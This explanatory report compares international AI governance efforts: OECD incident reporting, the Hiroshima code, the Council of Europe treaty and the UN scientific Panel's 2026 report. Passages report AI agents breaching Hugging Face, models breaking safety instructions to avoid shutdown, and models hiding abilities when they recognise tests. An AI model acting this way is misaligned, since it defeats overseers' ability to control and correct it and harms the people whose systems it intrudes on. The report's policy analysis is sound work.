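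Other organisations have adopted the OECD's terms to varying degrees. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes incidents in nearly the same words as the OECD. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, includes "near harms". Anyone comparing incident totals therefore has to check whether they include near misses.

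### One form for a refusal and a near miss

In 2025 the OECD published a form to go with the definitions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gathered 88 possible questions from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal on product recalls. It kept 29 of them, ten because they appeared in at least three of the sources and 19 to fill gaps.

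Only seven fields are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the event, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, country, product and company are optional, although a national authority can make them compulsory. A report can meet the minimum standard without naming the product, which makes it of little use to a regulator in another country who wants to know whether that product is on sale there.

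The benefits agency and the chemical attackers from the comparison of laws show how the form works. Suppose the agency's scoring model again refuses benefits to 20,000 people from one ethnic group, but this time police arrest the attackers before they make the weapon. The main entries might look like this.

| Field | Refused benefits | Foiled chemical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Part played by the AI system | Direct cause | Intentional misuse |
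| Severity | Serious incident | Serious hazard |
| Type of harm | Fundamental rights; economic | Physical |
| Quantity | 20,000 people affected | Blank |
| Critical function | Government operations | Blank |
| Task of the system | Prediction | Chatbot |
| OECD principles at stake | Fairness; accountability | Safety |
| Action taken | Remediation | Prevention |

If the developer had trained the scoring model on flawed data, the person reporting could also tick "human error". The form allows several answers on severity too. Whoever reported the Hugging Face breach could have marked it as an incident because it damaged the company, and as a serious hazard because of what it suggested about loss of control.

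Under SB 53, even the foiled attack would probably go unreported, since nobody was hurt. With the OECD's form, both camps could keep their own descriptions of the problem, and an official could search for both events in one database and see, for example, how often each kind involves deliberate misuse.

The official could not tell from the form which case deserved attention first. Its severity options are, in order, hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, so anyone who treats the list as a ranking will put a narrowly avoided massacre below a minor financial loss. The form also has no field for how likely the harm was or how many people might have died. People worried about catastrophe care most about those figures, which would have to go under "additional information".

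The reporting form also depends on people filling it in. When Perset and colleagues wrote, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor took its cases from news reports, and they planned to open it to submissions from anyone. News coverage favours events with visible victims. A near miss known only to the police and one company is unlikely to reach a journalist, so a database built from news reports will tend to undercount such events, which are evidence policymakers need before a disaster. The OECD lists its *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as non-binding, so it doesn't require any company to report incidents.

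### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The OECD also collects reports on what companies do to prevent harm. This work began in May 2023, when the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Hiroshima and started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 actions. The first is to identify and reduce risks, and the code's list of these includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, as well as discrimination, disinformation and violations of privacy. The list contains the main concerns of both sides in the quarrel over the open letters, and G7 governments agreed on it in the same year as that quarrel.

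The reporting framework followed in February 2025. Its first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Severe risks come up mostly in the sections on identifying risks and on security, where companies describe how they test models and handle incidents. Rights come up in questions on privacy, data quality and telling users when content is AI-generated. The last section is about spreading AI's benefits. Companies could decide which risks to discuss, and Bogen and colleagues suggest asking explicitly whether a company's safeguards address "both frontier and current/everyday harms".

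Twenty-four organisations had reported by late November 2025, nine of them Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, an OECD press release reposted by EACCNY, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as participants. It also says leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure.

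Bogen and colleagues were more critical after reading all 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a model, so readers could seldom make direct comparisons. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate current practice from plans. They tended to confirm that they had a privacy policy without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. Some developers under close public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own publications. One of the reviewers, Elham Tabassi, had co-chaired the OECD's expert group on incidents, so the criticism came from people who wanted the project to succeed.

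The OECD's more favourable verdict is compatible with theirs, because it rests on companies' unaudited reports about themselves. Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) points out that a listing on the OECD's website is neither an endorsement of a company's practices nor a certification that it follows the code. University of Tokyo researchers, whose interviews Bogen and colleagues summarise, found objections to ranking or scoring the reports, although a score would give careful companies more reason to take part.

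A second version in May 2026 addressed some of these complaints. It combines tick boxes with written answers and separates the developers of models from the businesses that use them. More than 50 organisations promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counted 31 reports between June and September.

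The new questions on AI agents have already produced answers a regulator could use. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 have specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. The UN Panel partly blamed the agents' environment for the Hugging Face breach, and these answers suggest that many organisations do not examine their agents' environments closely, or at least do not report doing so.

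### Countries outside the OECD

No African country belongs to the OECD, nor do most developing countries elsewhere. Some non-members, such as Brazil and Egypt, have endorsed the AI Principles. India helped shape the incident form through the Global Partnership on AI, a wider group of governments that has merged its work with the OECD's. The Hiroshima process has a "Friends Group" of 57 countries. But a government that joins after others have drafted a text has little say over its terms. The Costa Rican co-chair of the UN session in July 2026 cited an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

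Membership also limits who can report. Bogen and colleagues explain that an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or that has endorsed the Principles. China meets none of these conditions, so the Chinese developers of some of the most widely used open-weight models cannot take part, even voluntarily.

The incident form has no entry for missed benefits. If a clinic cannot afford an AI diagnostic tool, its loss is neither an incident nor a hazard, because the loss did not come from an event that an AI system caused. The Hiroshima questions on sharing benefits are more relevant, but they cover only what companies choose to offer, so the answers do not show which benefits countries lack.

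Countries that do adopt the same terms may still attach different duties to them. At the UN session, Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said his firm had tried to use AI to match requirements across rulebooks but had trouble with words such as "transparency". He said a company meets one international standard's transparency requirement by making its model explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it has to keep logs and other evidence.

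## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

Governments that share definitions can still attach different duties to them, and they usually settle those duties by treaty. The first treaty to attempt this for AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system and adds obligations for the states that join, but too few have ratified it so far for those obligations to take effect.

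The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states that works mainly on human rights. It is based in Strasbourg and is separate from the EU. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, joined the negotiations on AI, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiators, so they knew about the warnings of catastrophe. But they could write only about subjects within the organisation's mandate, so the treaty deals with AI where it threatens human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

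### What a party must do

Article 1 aims to make everything people do with an AI system, from its design to its retirement, fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty creates no new human rights. If a recruitment program rejects a woman because of her sex, for example, that is already discrimination. The treaty adds a duty on her government to check that existing law still protects her when software makes the decision.

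Most of the treaty's duties require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws are already sufficient need not pass new ones. Under the explanatory report, administrative guidance and other measures without legal force also count.

| Articles | Duty of each party | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights | Covers only obligations the party already has |
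| 5 | Protect democratic institutions, courts, public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely | Measures need only "seek to" do this |
| 6–13 | Apply seven principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, safe innovation | In a way that suits the party's own legal system |
| 14–15 | Provide remedies, a way to complain and procedural safeguards | The main duties apply only to systems that significantly affect human rights |
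| 16(1)–(3) | Identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks | Measures vary with the severity and probability of harm |
| 16(4) | Assess the need for bans or moratoriums | The party decides which uses, if any, to ban |
| 23–26 | Attend a conference of the parties, report to it, share information and set up independent oversight at home | No international inspectors and no court |

The treaty would fully cover the hypothetical benefits agency, whose scoring model wrongly refused 20,000 claimants from one ethnic group, because the agency is a public authority. It would also cover any company that runs the system under contract. Colorado's new law, by contrast, may not cover the agency at all. The treaty's explanatory report mentions welfare benefits as an area where AI could violate rights across a whole society. A country bound by the treaty would have to make sure that claimants could get enough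 information to contest their refusals and could complain to a competent authority. It would also have to require monitoring for harm to human rights, which could reveal a pattern that no single claimant can see. These duties fall on the country, so claimants would usually have to rely on whatever national law it had passed or kept.

Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party judges for itself what is incompatible and whether a milder measure would do, so a government could consider a ban on live facial recognition in public places, for example, reject it and still comply. The article therefore draws no red line, since the parties have not agreed on any use that they must all forbid. The explanatory report adds that any ban should come with a procedure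 for reviewing and possibly lifting it.

Supervision depends mainly on the parties themselves. Each must send the conference of the parties a report within two years of joining and at intervals after that. The conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each party must also give a domestic oversight body the independence, powers, expertise and resources to check compliance. This is one of the treaty's firmer requirements because it is not qualified by "where appropriate".

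### The compromise on private companies

The treaty covers private companies, which develop frontier models, on looser terms than public bodies. Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from private activities in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. A party can do this by applying the treaty's main obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and may change its declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, the other measures may be voluntary. A government could therefore argue that it had met its treaty obligation by promoting a voluntary code of conduct for companies.

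Press accounts of the talks described the United States as the main advocate of flexibility, with support from Britain and Canada among others. These governments wanted a treaty that bound public bodies and let each state choose whether to cover companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, in effect wanted the same, having called for a treaty "addressed to all stakeholders". PACE nevertheless "warmly" welcomed the final draft. The United States had a strong position because most of the leading developers are American, and a treaty it refused to sign would not have covered them.

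In early 2024, dozens of civil-society organisations wrote open letters asking negotiators to hold companies and governments to the same standard and to drop the blanket exemptions for national security, but the negotiators did neither. When the treaty opened for signature, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had contributed to the drafting, told Reuters that its obligations were too broad and had too many caveats to be reliably enforceable. Her criticism describes the text fairly, but a stricter treaty might not have protected more people, because the governments that asked for the caveats could have refused to join.

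The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces the parties' statements, including three declarations on private companies that show how far the parties' choices can differ.

| Signatory | Date | How it will cover private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2024 | Applies the treaty's principles and obligations to them |
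| Ukraine | May 2025 | Takes "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify |
| EU | May 2026 | Applies the principles and obligations through its AI Act |

The EU's choice looks the most demanding, but it relies on the AI Act to implement the treaty, and the EU has since postponed part of that Act. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's annex, which are closest to the treaty's concerns, now start in December 2027. Until then the EU would have to rely mostly on its data protection and equality law, which its declaration allows by mentioning other EU legislation. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk already apply, so the EU will be implementing a human-rights treaty partly through rules on chemical weapons and loss of control, although the treaty would have let it choose a much weaker option.

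### National security, defence and the weapons talks

The treaty has separate exceptions for national security and defence. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The explanatory report describes a narrow exception, with the treaty still covering ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security. The EU had little reason to resist the exception, because its AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes.

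The exception for activities related to a state's security interests may matter more as governments come to describe advanced AI as a security problem. When Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the British government could plausibly argue that the work protects national security and leave it outside the treaty. It would be harder to make that argument for a company's commercial release of the same model, because selling subscriptions is not obviously related to a state's security interests.

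Article 3(4) excludes defence from the treaty entirely. The drafters copied the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which put national defence outside the organisation's remit long before any negotiation over AI. Even if all the negotiators had wanted limits on military AI, they would have needed another forum to agree on them.

For weapons, that forum is the group of governmental experts in Geneva, which works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Since 2023 its task has been to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it should be binding. The group had to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The parties work by consensus, so a single objector can block a protocol that most states want. Military uses of AI unrelated to weapons, such as logistics, fall outside both the group's task and the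 Council of Europe's treaty.

### Whether a human-rights treaty can reach catastrophe

The treaty does not mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. The strongest argument that it covers them anyway starts with the right to life. A chemical attack that kills 60 people deprives each of them of that right, and governments must protect people from dangers created by private actors as well as refrain from killing. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. Article 4 of the AI treaty requires parties to keep AI activities consistent with obligations such as this duty to protect life. By analogy, a government that ignored a specific warning about a dangerous model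 might breach its duties.

The analogy weakens when the warning is less specific. The Turkish experts had identified one site, one gas and a known way for it to explode. Experts on loss of control disagree about whether it will happen, let alone when and through which system. A court would ask what the authorities knew or ought to have known, and would find it hard to fault a minister who had read the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and concluded that the question was open. Human-rights law therefore has its own version of the evidence dilemma, because it is strongest once a danger is well documented, which for some catastrophes will be too late.

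Article 16 is more promising because it concerns risk assessment, which does not require certainty. Parties must take account of the severity and probability of potential harm, and the explanatory report adds how long the harm would last and whether it could be reversed. Reversibility is especially relevant to existential risk, because an existential catastrophe, unlike others, would be permanent. An assessor who follows the report cannot dismiss an irreversible harm merely because it is unlikely.

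The Council of Europe's Committee on AI, which negotiated the treaty, adopted an optional method for these assessments in November 2024. HUDERIA, the Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment, has four parts:

1. Assessors analyse the system's context and decide whether it needs closer study.
2. They consult people whom the system may affect.
3. They rate possible harms by scale (how grave), scope (how many people), reversibility and probability.
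4. They draw up a plan to prevent or reduce the harms, and return to the assessment as the system changes.

The benefits system would rate high on scope. Its harm is partly reversible, because the agency can pay what it owes but cannot undo an eviction. A model that helps with chemical weapons would rate worst on scale and reversibility, but any estimate of its probability would be close to guesswork. HUDERIA at least rates both risks by the same criteria. The OECD's incident form cannot do this because it has no field for likelihood. Consultation is harder to apply to the chemical weapons case. An agency can find claimants and ask how the system treats them, but nobody can say in advance who the victims of a chemical attack will be, and a threat to humanity affects everyone. HUDERIA also sets no threshold like California's 50 casualties, so two governments could reach the same rating and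 still disagree about whether to release the model.

The explanatory report comes closest to addressing loss of control in its comments on Article 15, which deals with safeguards for people whose rights a system significantly affects. It says that human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The overseers should also have the training and authority to do their job. The wording on constraints is highly relevant to the concern that a system might resist being switched off. But it concerns systems that make or shape decisions about people's rights, and the report says at the outset that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

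The case against relying on the treaty rests on its omissions. It sets no threshold of computing power or capability for deciding which models a state should examine, whereas California and the EU each set one. It provides for no inspections by other parties or by an international body. Its risk provisions refer to a system's "context and intended use", and a chemical attack is neither what a chatbot's developer intends nor part of the context in which most people use it. A careful government would include foreseeable misuse, but the treaty does not require this. The misuse described in the preamble is repression, such as unlawful surveillance and censorship.

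Article 16(2)(g) requires testing before first use and after significant changes, "where appropriate", so critics slightly overstate the problem when they sometimes say that the treaty imposes no duty before deployment. The explanatory report suggests that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. The more serious weaknesses are that each party decides when testing is appropriate and that the treaty attaches no consequence to a failed test. If a developer found that its model gives expert help with a weapon, the treaty alone would not stop the release.

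Another gap is Article 3(3), which exempts research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how uncertain that boundary is. If the models behind the agents were still unreleased, the exemption would seem to apply. But agents that break into another company's computers may reach personal data, which would bring the test back within the treaty. The treaty also does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether a model used only by a company's own staff counts.

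The research exemption leaves one useful duty in place. Under Article 25, parties must exchange information, as appropriate, about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that emerge in research. This exchange could inform a foreign government of a laboratory incident, which California's incident reports are not designed to do. It would not have helped with the Hugging Face breach, because the treaty was not in force at the time and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

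Together, these provisions give governments that already want to regulate frontier models another legal reason to do so, but others can comply by concentrating on discrimination and privacy. The treaty is better suited to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which surveillance, disinformation and distrust gradually leave a society unable to recover from a shock. Article 5 protects the courts, democratic institutions and public debate through which a society notices and corrects such damage. Article 16 requires continued monitoring, and neither article depends on a prediction about superintelligence.

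Even so, a human-rights treaty can cover only part of what people mean by existential risk. The deaths of everyone alive can count as violations of the right to life. Longtermists also place great weight on the loss of all the people who would otherwise have lived, which is much harder to express as a violation of anyone's rights.

The parties could close some of these gaps later. The preamble says further instruments may supplement the treaty, so a protocol could set thresholds for frontier models, much as the Kyoto Protocol added emission targets to the climate convention. Amending the treaty itself would be slower because every party must accept a change before it takes effect.

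### Two of the five ratifications it needs

The treaty does not bind any state yet. Article 30 requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

The EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A month later Albania became the 21st signatory, by the Council of Europe's count (2026). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification on 28 October and no further action on the treaty up to 9 November. Of the two ratifications, only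 Bosnia's counts towards the three required from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. If three more states, at least two of them members, ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Some websites list the treaty as already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date it takes effect and names Britain, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. However, the Dutch Treaty Database shows no ratification by Britain or Norway and does not list France even as a signatory.

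No EU country has signed separately from the EU, so the missing member-state ratifications will probably have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside it. Fifteen of those have signed, including Britain, Switzerland and Ukraine, while Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. The non-European signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, where the United States and Britain refused to endorse a non-binding statement. Both had signed the treaty five months earlier, on its opening day. But a new US administration had taken office in between, and its representative told the Delhi summit that it totally rejected global governance of AI, so American ratification looks unlikely.

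The preamble calls for a "globally applicable" framework, but most of the world cannot yet join. Only the Council's members, the EU and the non-member states that took part in the negotiations may sign now. China, India, Brazil and every African country must wait until the treaty is in force, and each will then need an invitation that all existing parties agree to. Those that joined would get little help with the AI divide. The treaty asks parties to promote digital skills at home and encourages them to help other states follow its terms, but it provides no money, computing power or access to models.

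## The UN scientific panel and its first report

Most countries can join the Council of Europe's treaty only by invitation, but every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly. Between March 2024 and August 2025 the Assembly adopted four texts on civilian AI. None of them requires states to regulate AI, but the last created the 40-member scientific Panel, which published its first report in July 2026.

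### Four texts from the General Assembly

| Text | Main concern | Words for danger |
|---|---|---|
| US-led resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Development and human rights | "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", last in a longer list |
| China-led resolution 78/311, July 2024 | The AI divide | "potential risks and challenges" |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Digital divides and human rights | "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" |
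| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Shared evidence and discussion | "opportunities, risks and impacts" |

The American resolution is milder than the speech that introduced it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the US representative spoke of the many existential challenges AI poses. But the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) treats risks mostly as obstacles to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 aims for reducing poverty and protecting the planet. It also mentions discrimination, invasions of privacy and wider digital divides. It defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and respectful of human rights, among other things, but the definition does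 not require that people be able to stop them. The resolution mentions human oversight later, mainly as the review of automated decisions.

China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), asks richer countries for money, training and technology transfer on agreed terms. China and the United States backed each other's resolutions. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* counted China among 123 co-sponsors of the American resolution and quoted China's ambassador, Fu Cong, calling the two complementary. However, the Chinese text calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu used the occasion to attack a proposed US rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chips. The next paragraph of the resolution asks states to counteract racism and algorithmic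 bias, so the text covers discrimination against both businesses and people.

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* comes closest to the language of existential risk when it refers to risks for humanity. It ties the response to sustainable development and human rights, which makes the phrase acceptable to nearly everyone and leaves the unknown risks unspecified. In the compact, governments also committed to creating the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

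The Assembly carried out that commitment by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The two blocs that spoke about it praised different things. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, stressed capacity-building and warned that the group's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its priorities. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

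### Who sits on the Panel, and who objected

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the Panel's rules. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they represent neither a government nor an employer. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures.

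One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as co-chairs. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States, and eight members are from Africa.

The Assembly asked the Panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular themes. Governments do not approve the text. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the Panel's ability to provide evidence. When a reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, he repeated that making recommendations was not the Panel's role.

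The report does not strictly follow that rule, because it makes two statements that a minister would reasonably take as advice. It calls a permanent UN platform for developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". It also describes moving from moderating content to regulating the design of persuasive systems as the most urgent change needed in governance.

The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members cast no vote. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on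 peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of regulating technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Her criticism fits the Panel poorly, because the Panel is not allowed to recommend regulation. It could apply better to what other governments later do with the Panel's findings.

Ukraine supported the Panel but had serious reservations about Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one name without withholding its vote from the other 39.

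Even the supporters wanted different things from the new body. China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Cyprus, speaking for the EU and several other countries, asked for scientific excellence and independence. Britain asked members to agree on how to write reports and handle differences of opinion, and then to publish those procedures.

### Deepfakes and jobs

The members first met in March and released their preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Ressa said they wrote it in about a month and a half, with figures through May. The report covers seven domains, including AI science, the economy, human rights, child safety and governance (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It shows signs of haste in places, where it gives some numbers different meanings in different chapters.

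The Panel discusses sexual deepfakes under both human rights and child safety. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, which assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The first figure is an estimate of victims, the second is a count of files that one organisation examined, and neither is a world total. Vergnolle's figure of at least 23,000 images for Grok alone suggests how much the charity's count leaves out.

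The Panel is less careful about adult victims. It says in one chapter that women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake *pornography*, but in another that about 99% of deepfake *videos* target women and girls. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the deepfakes of politicians that the Panel describes a page later.

On jobs, the Panel relies on some of the same research as the International AI Safety Report. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, the group most likely to show an effect,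 and the Panel does not describe the Danish result as limited to the young.

The report handles economic forecasts much better. Cautious estimates are that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while intermediate ones are that it will raise economic output by 5% to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output grows tenfold while real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from about 60% towards zero. The Panel then cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, in which most of the disagreement was within each scenario for AI's progress rather than between scenarios. People who agreed about how fast AI would improve still disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it. That finding is useful to a labour ministry because it means better predictions about AI models will not settle the argument about jobs.

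The executive summary is less accurate on the history of work. According to the economics chapter, about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary omits the country, changes 1940 to 1945 and gives the share as "over 60%".

### The AI divide in figures

The Panel first defines the AI divide as a gap in access, then widens the definition to include the capacity to influence how AI develops. A country whose citizens all use a foreign chatbot would have closed the gap in access but would still depend on standards and safeguards that others chose.

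| In 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The United States had five times China's share of this computing power but produced fewer than twice as many notable models. Computing power alone is therefore a poor measure of output, though it may matter more for the largest models. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models, so firms make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release, even in the two leading countries.

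The Panel also cites a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development agency for the estimate that 118 countries take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The figure describes exclusion from smaller forums such as the OECD and the early summits. It cannot include the General Assembly, where all members could take part in adopting the 2024 resolutions, and it predates the New Delhi declaration, which about 90 countries and organisations endorsed. According to the same chapter, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Developing countries lack expertise, but most governments in advanced economies also lack technical staff who can keep up with the technology.

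The report's best example of overlapping concerns is language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise AI for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. Tigrinya speakers therefore miss out on good AI and are exposed to dangerous AI for the same reason, and a government that paid for better language data would be addressing both problems.

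### Loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI deals with loss of control mainly in a chapter on AI agents. It concludes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that there is no scientific way to guarantee that agents will follow instructions. It cites laboratory tests in which models broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and hide what they can do. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code.

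This evidence supports the claim that control is not assured, but it is much less useful for judging how likely a serious loss of control is. The Panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain agency, but gives no reference in that paragraph. Its source for the weakness of existing control methods is *Corrigibility*, a theoretical paper that Soares and colleagues published in 2015, long before today's agents existed. The conclusion may well be right, and the breach of Hugging Face in the same summer made it harder to dismiss. But a sceptical delegate who checked the references would find less support than the wording suggests.

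The Panel also records less disagreement here than about wages. Its chapters do not set out the dispute over extinction that the International AI Safety Report broke into steps. They refer to "catastrophic outcomes" and do not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The co-chairs spoke more bluntly in the press release from the United Nations (2026), where Ressa said the risks to "our species" were too high.

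Ressa said at the launch that the report included only the minimum on which all the members agreed, and described it as the floor of their concern, not the ceiling. But the disclaimer at the front claims only "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It also describes the agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Readers therefore cannot tell which findings some members doubted. The UN's climate panel deals with this by attaching terms such as "high confidence" and "low confidence" to its conclusions, and the AI Panel could do the same without recommending anything.

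Such labels would have helped in the discussion of elections. One chapter refers to documented cases of deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections, but a later case study notes that experts disagree about whether AI-enabled interference explains several of the examples. The case study includes Romania's annulled presidential election, where a social media platform's role remains in dispute.

### Why waiting teaches less about catastrophes

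The Panel's report centers on the evidence dilemma, the risk that clear evidence will arrive too late to act on. The dilemma applies to every kind of AI harm but is much worse for some than for others.

When a harm happens often, waiting to regulate means more victims but also more evidence. If an image tool produces thousands of abusive pictures a month, the regulator learns each month who the victims are, how the tool works and whether a new filter helps. It can then ban the tool, and relax the ban later if it proves too broad.

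If a catastrophe has never happened, another year without it provides very little evidence about how likely it is. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the chance of some disaster is 1% a year or 0.1% a year. After one year without the disaster, the official should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 49.8%. After ten such years, it would still be 47.7%. Yet if the higher figure were correct, the chance of the disaster during that decade would have been nearly 10%. Direct evidence would come only from the disaster itself, and if the disaster were irreversible, nobody could use that evidence to correct the policy.

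Governments therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests and near misses, and the Panel describes several obstacles to getting it. Companies mostly design their own safety tests and choose which data to share. Models may have memorised published test questions. Some may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a reassuring result could come from a safe model or from one that hides its abilities.

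In response, the Panel describes independent assessment like that used for medicines and aircraft, methods for examining what happens inside a model, monitoring after release, and incident databases. It judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". That judgment seems right for frequent harms, which monitoring can count, but more doubtful for a system that becomes dangerous only once it has enough freedom to act, because monitoring after release may begin too late.

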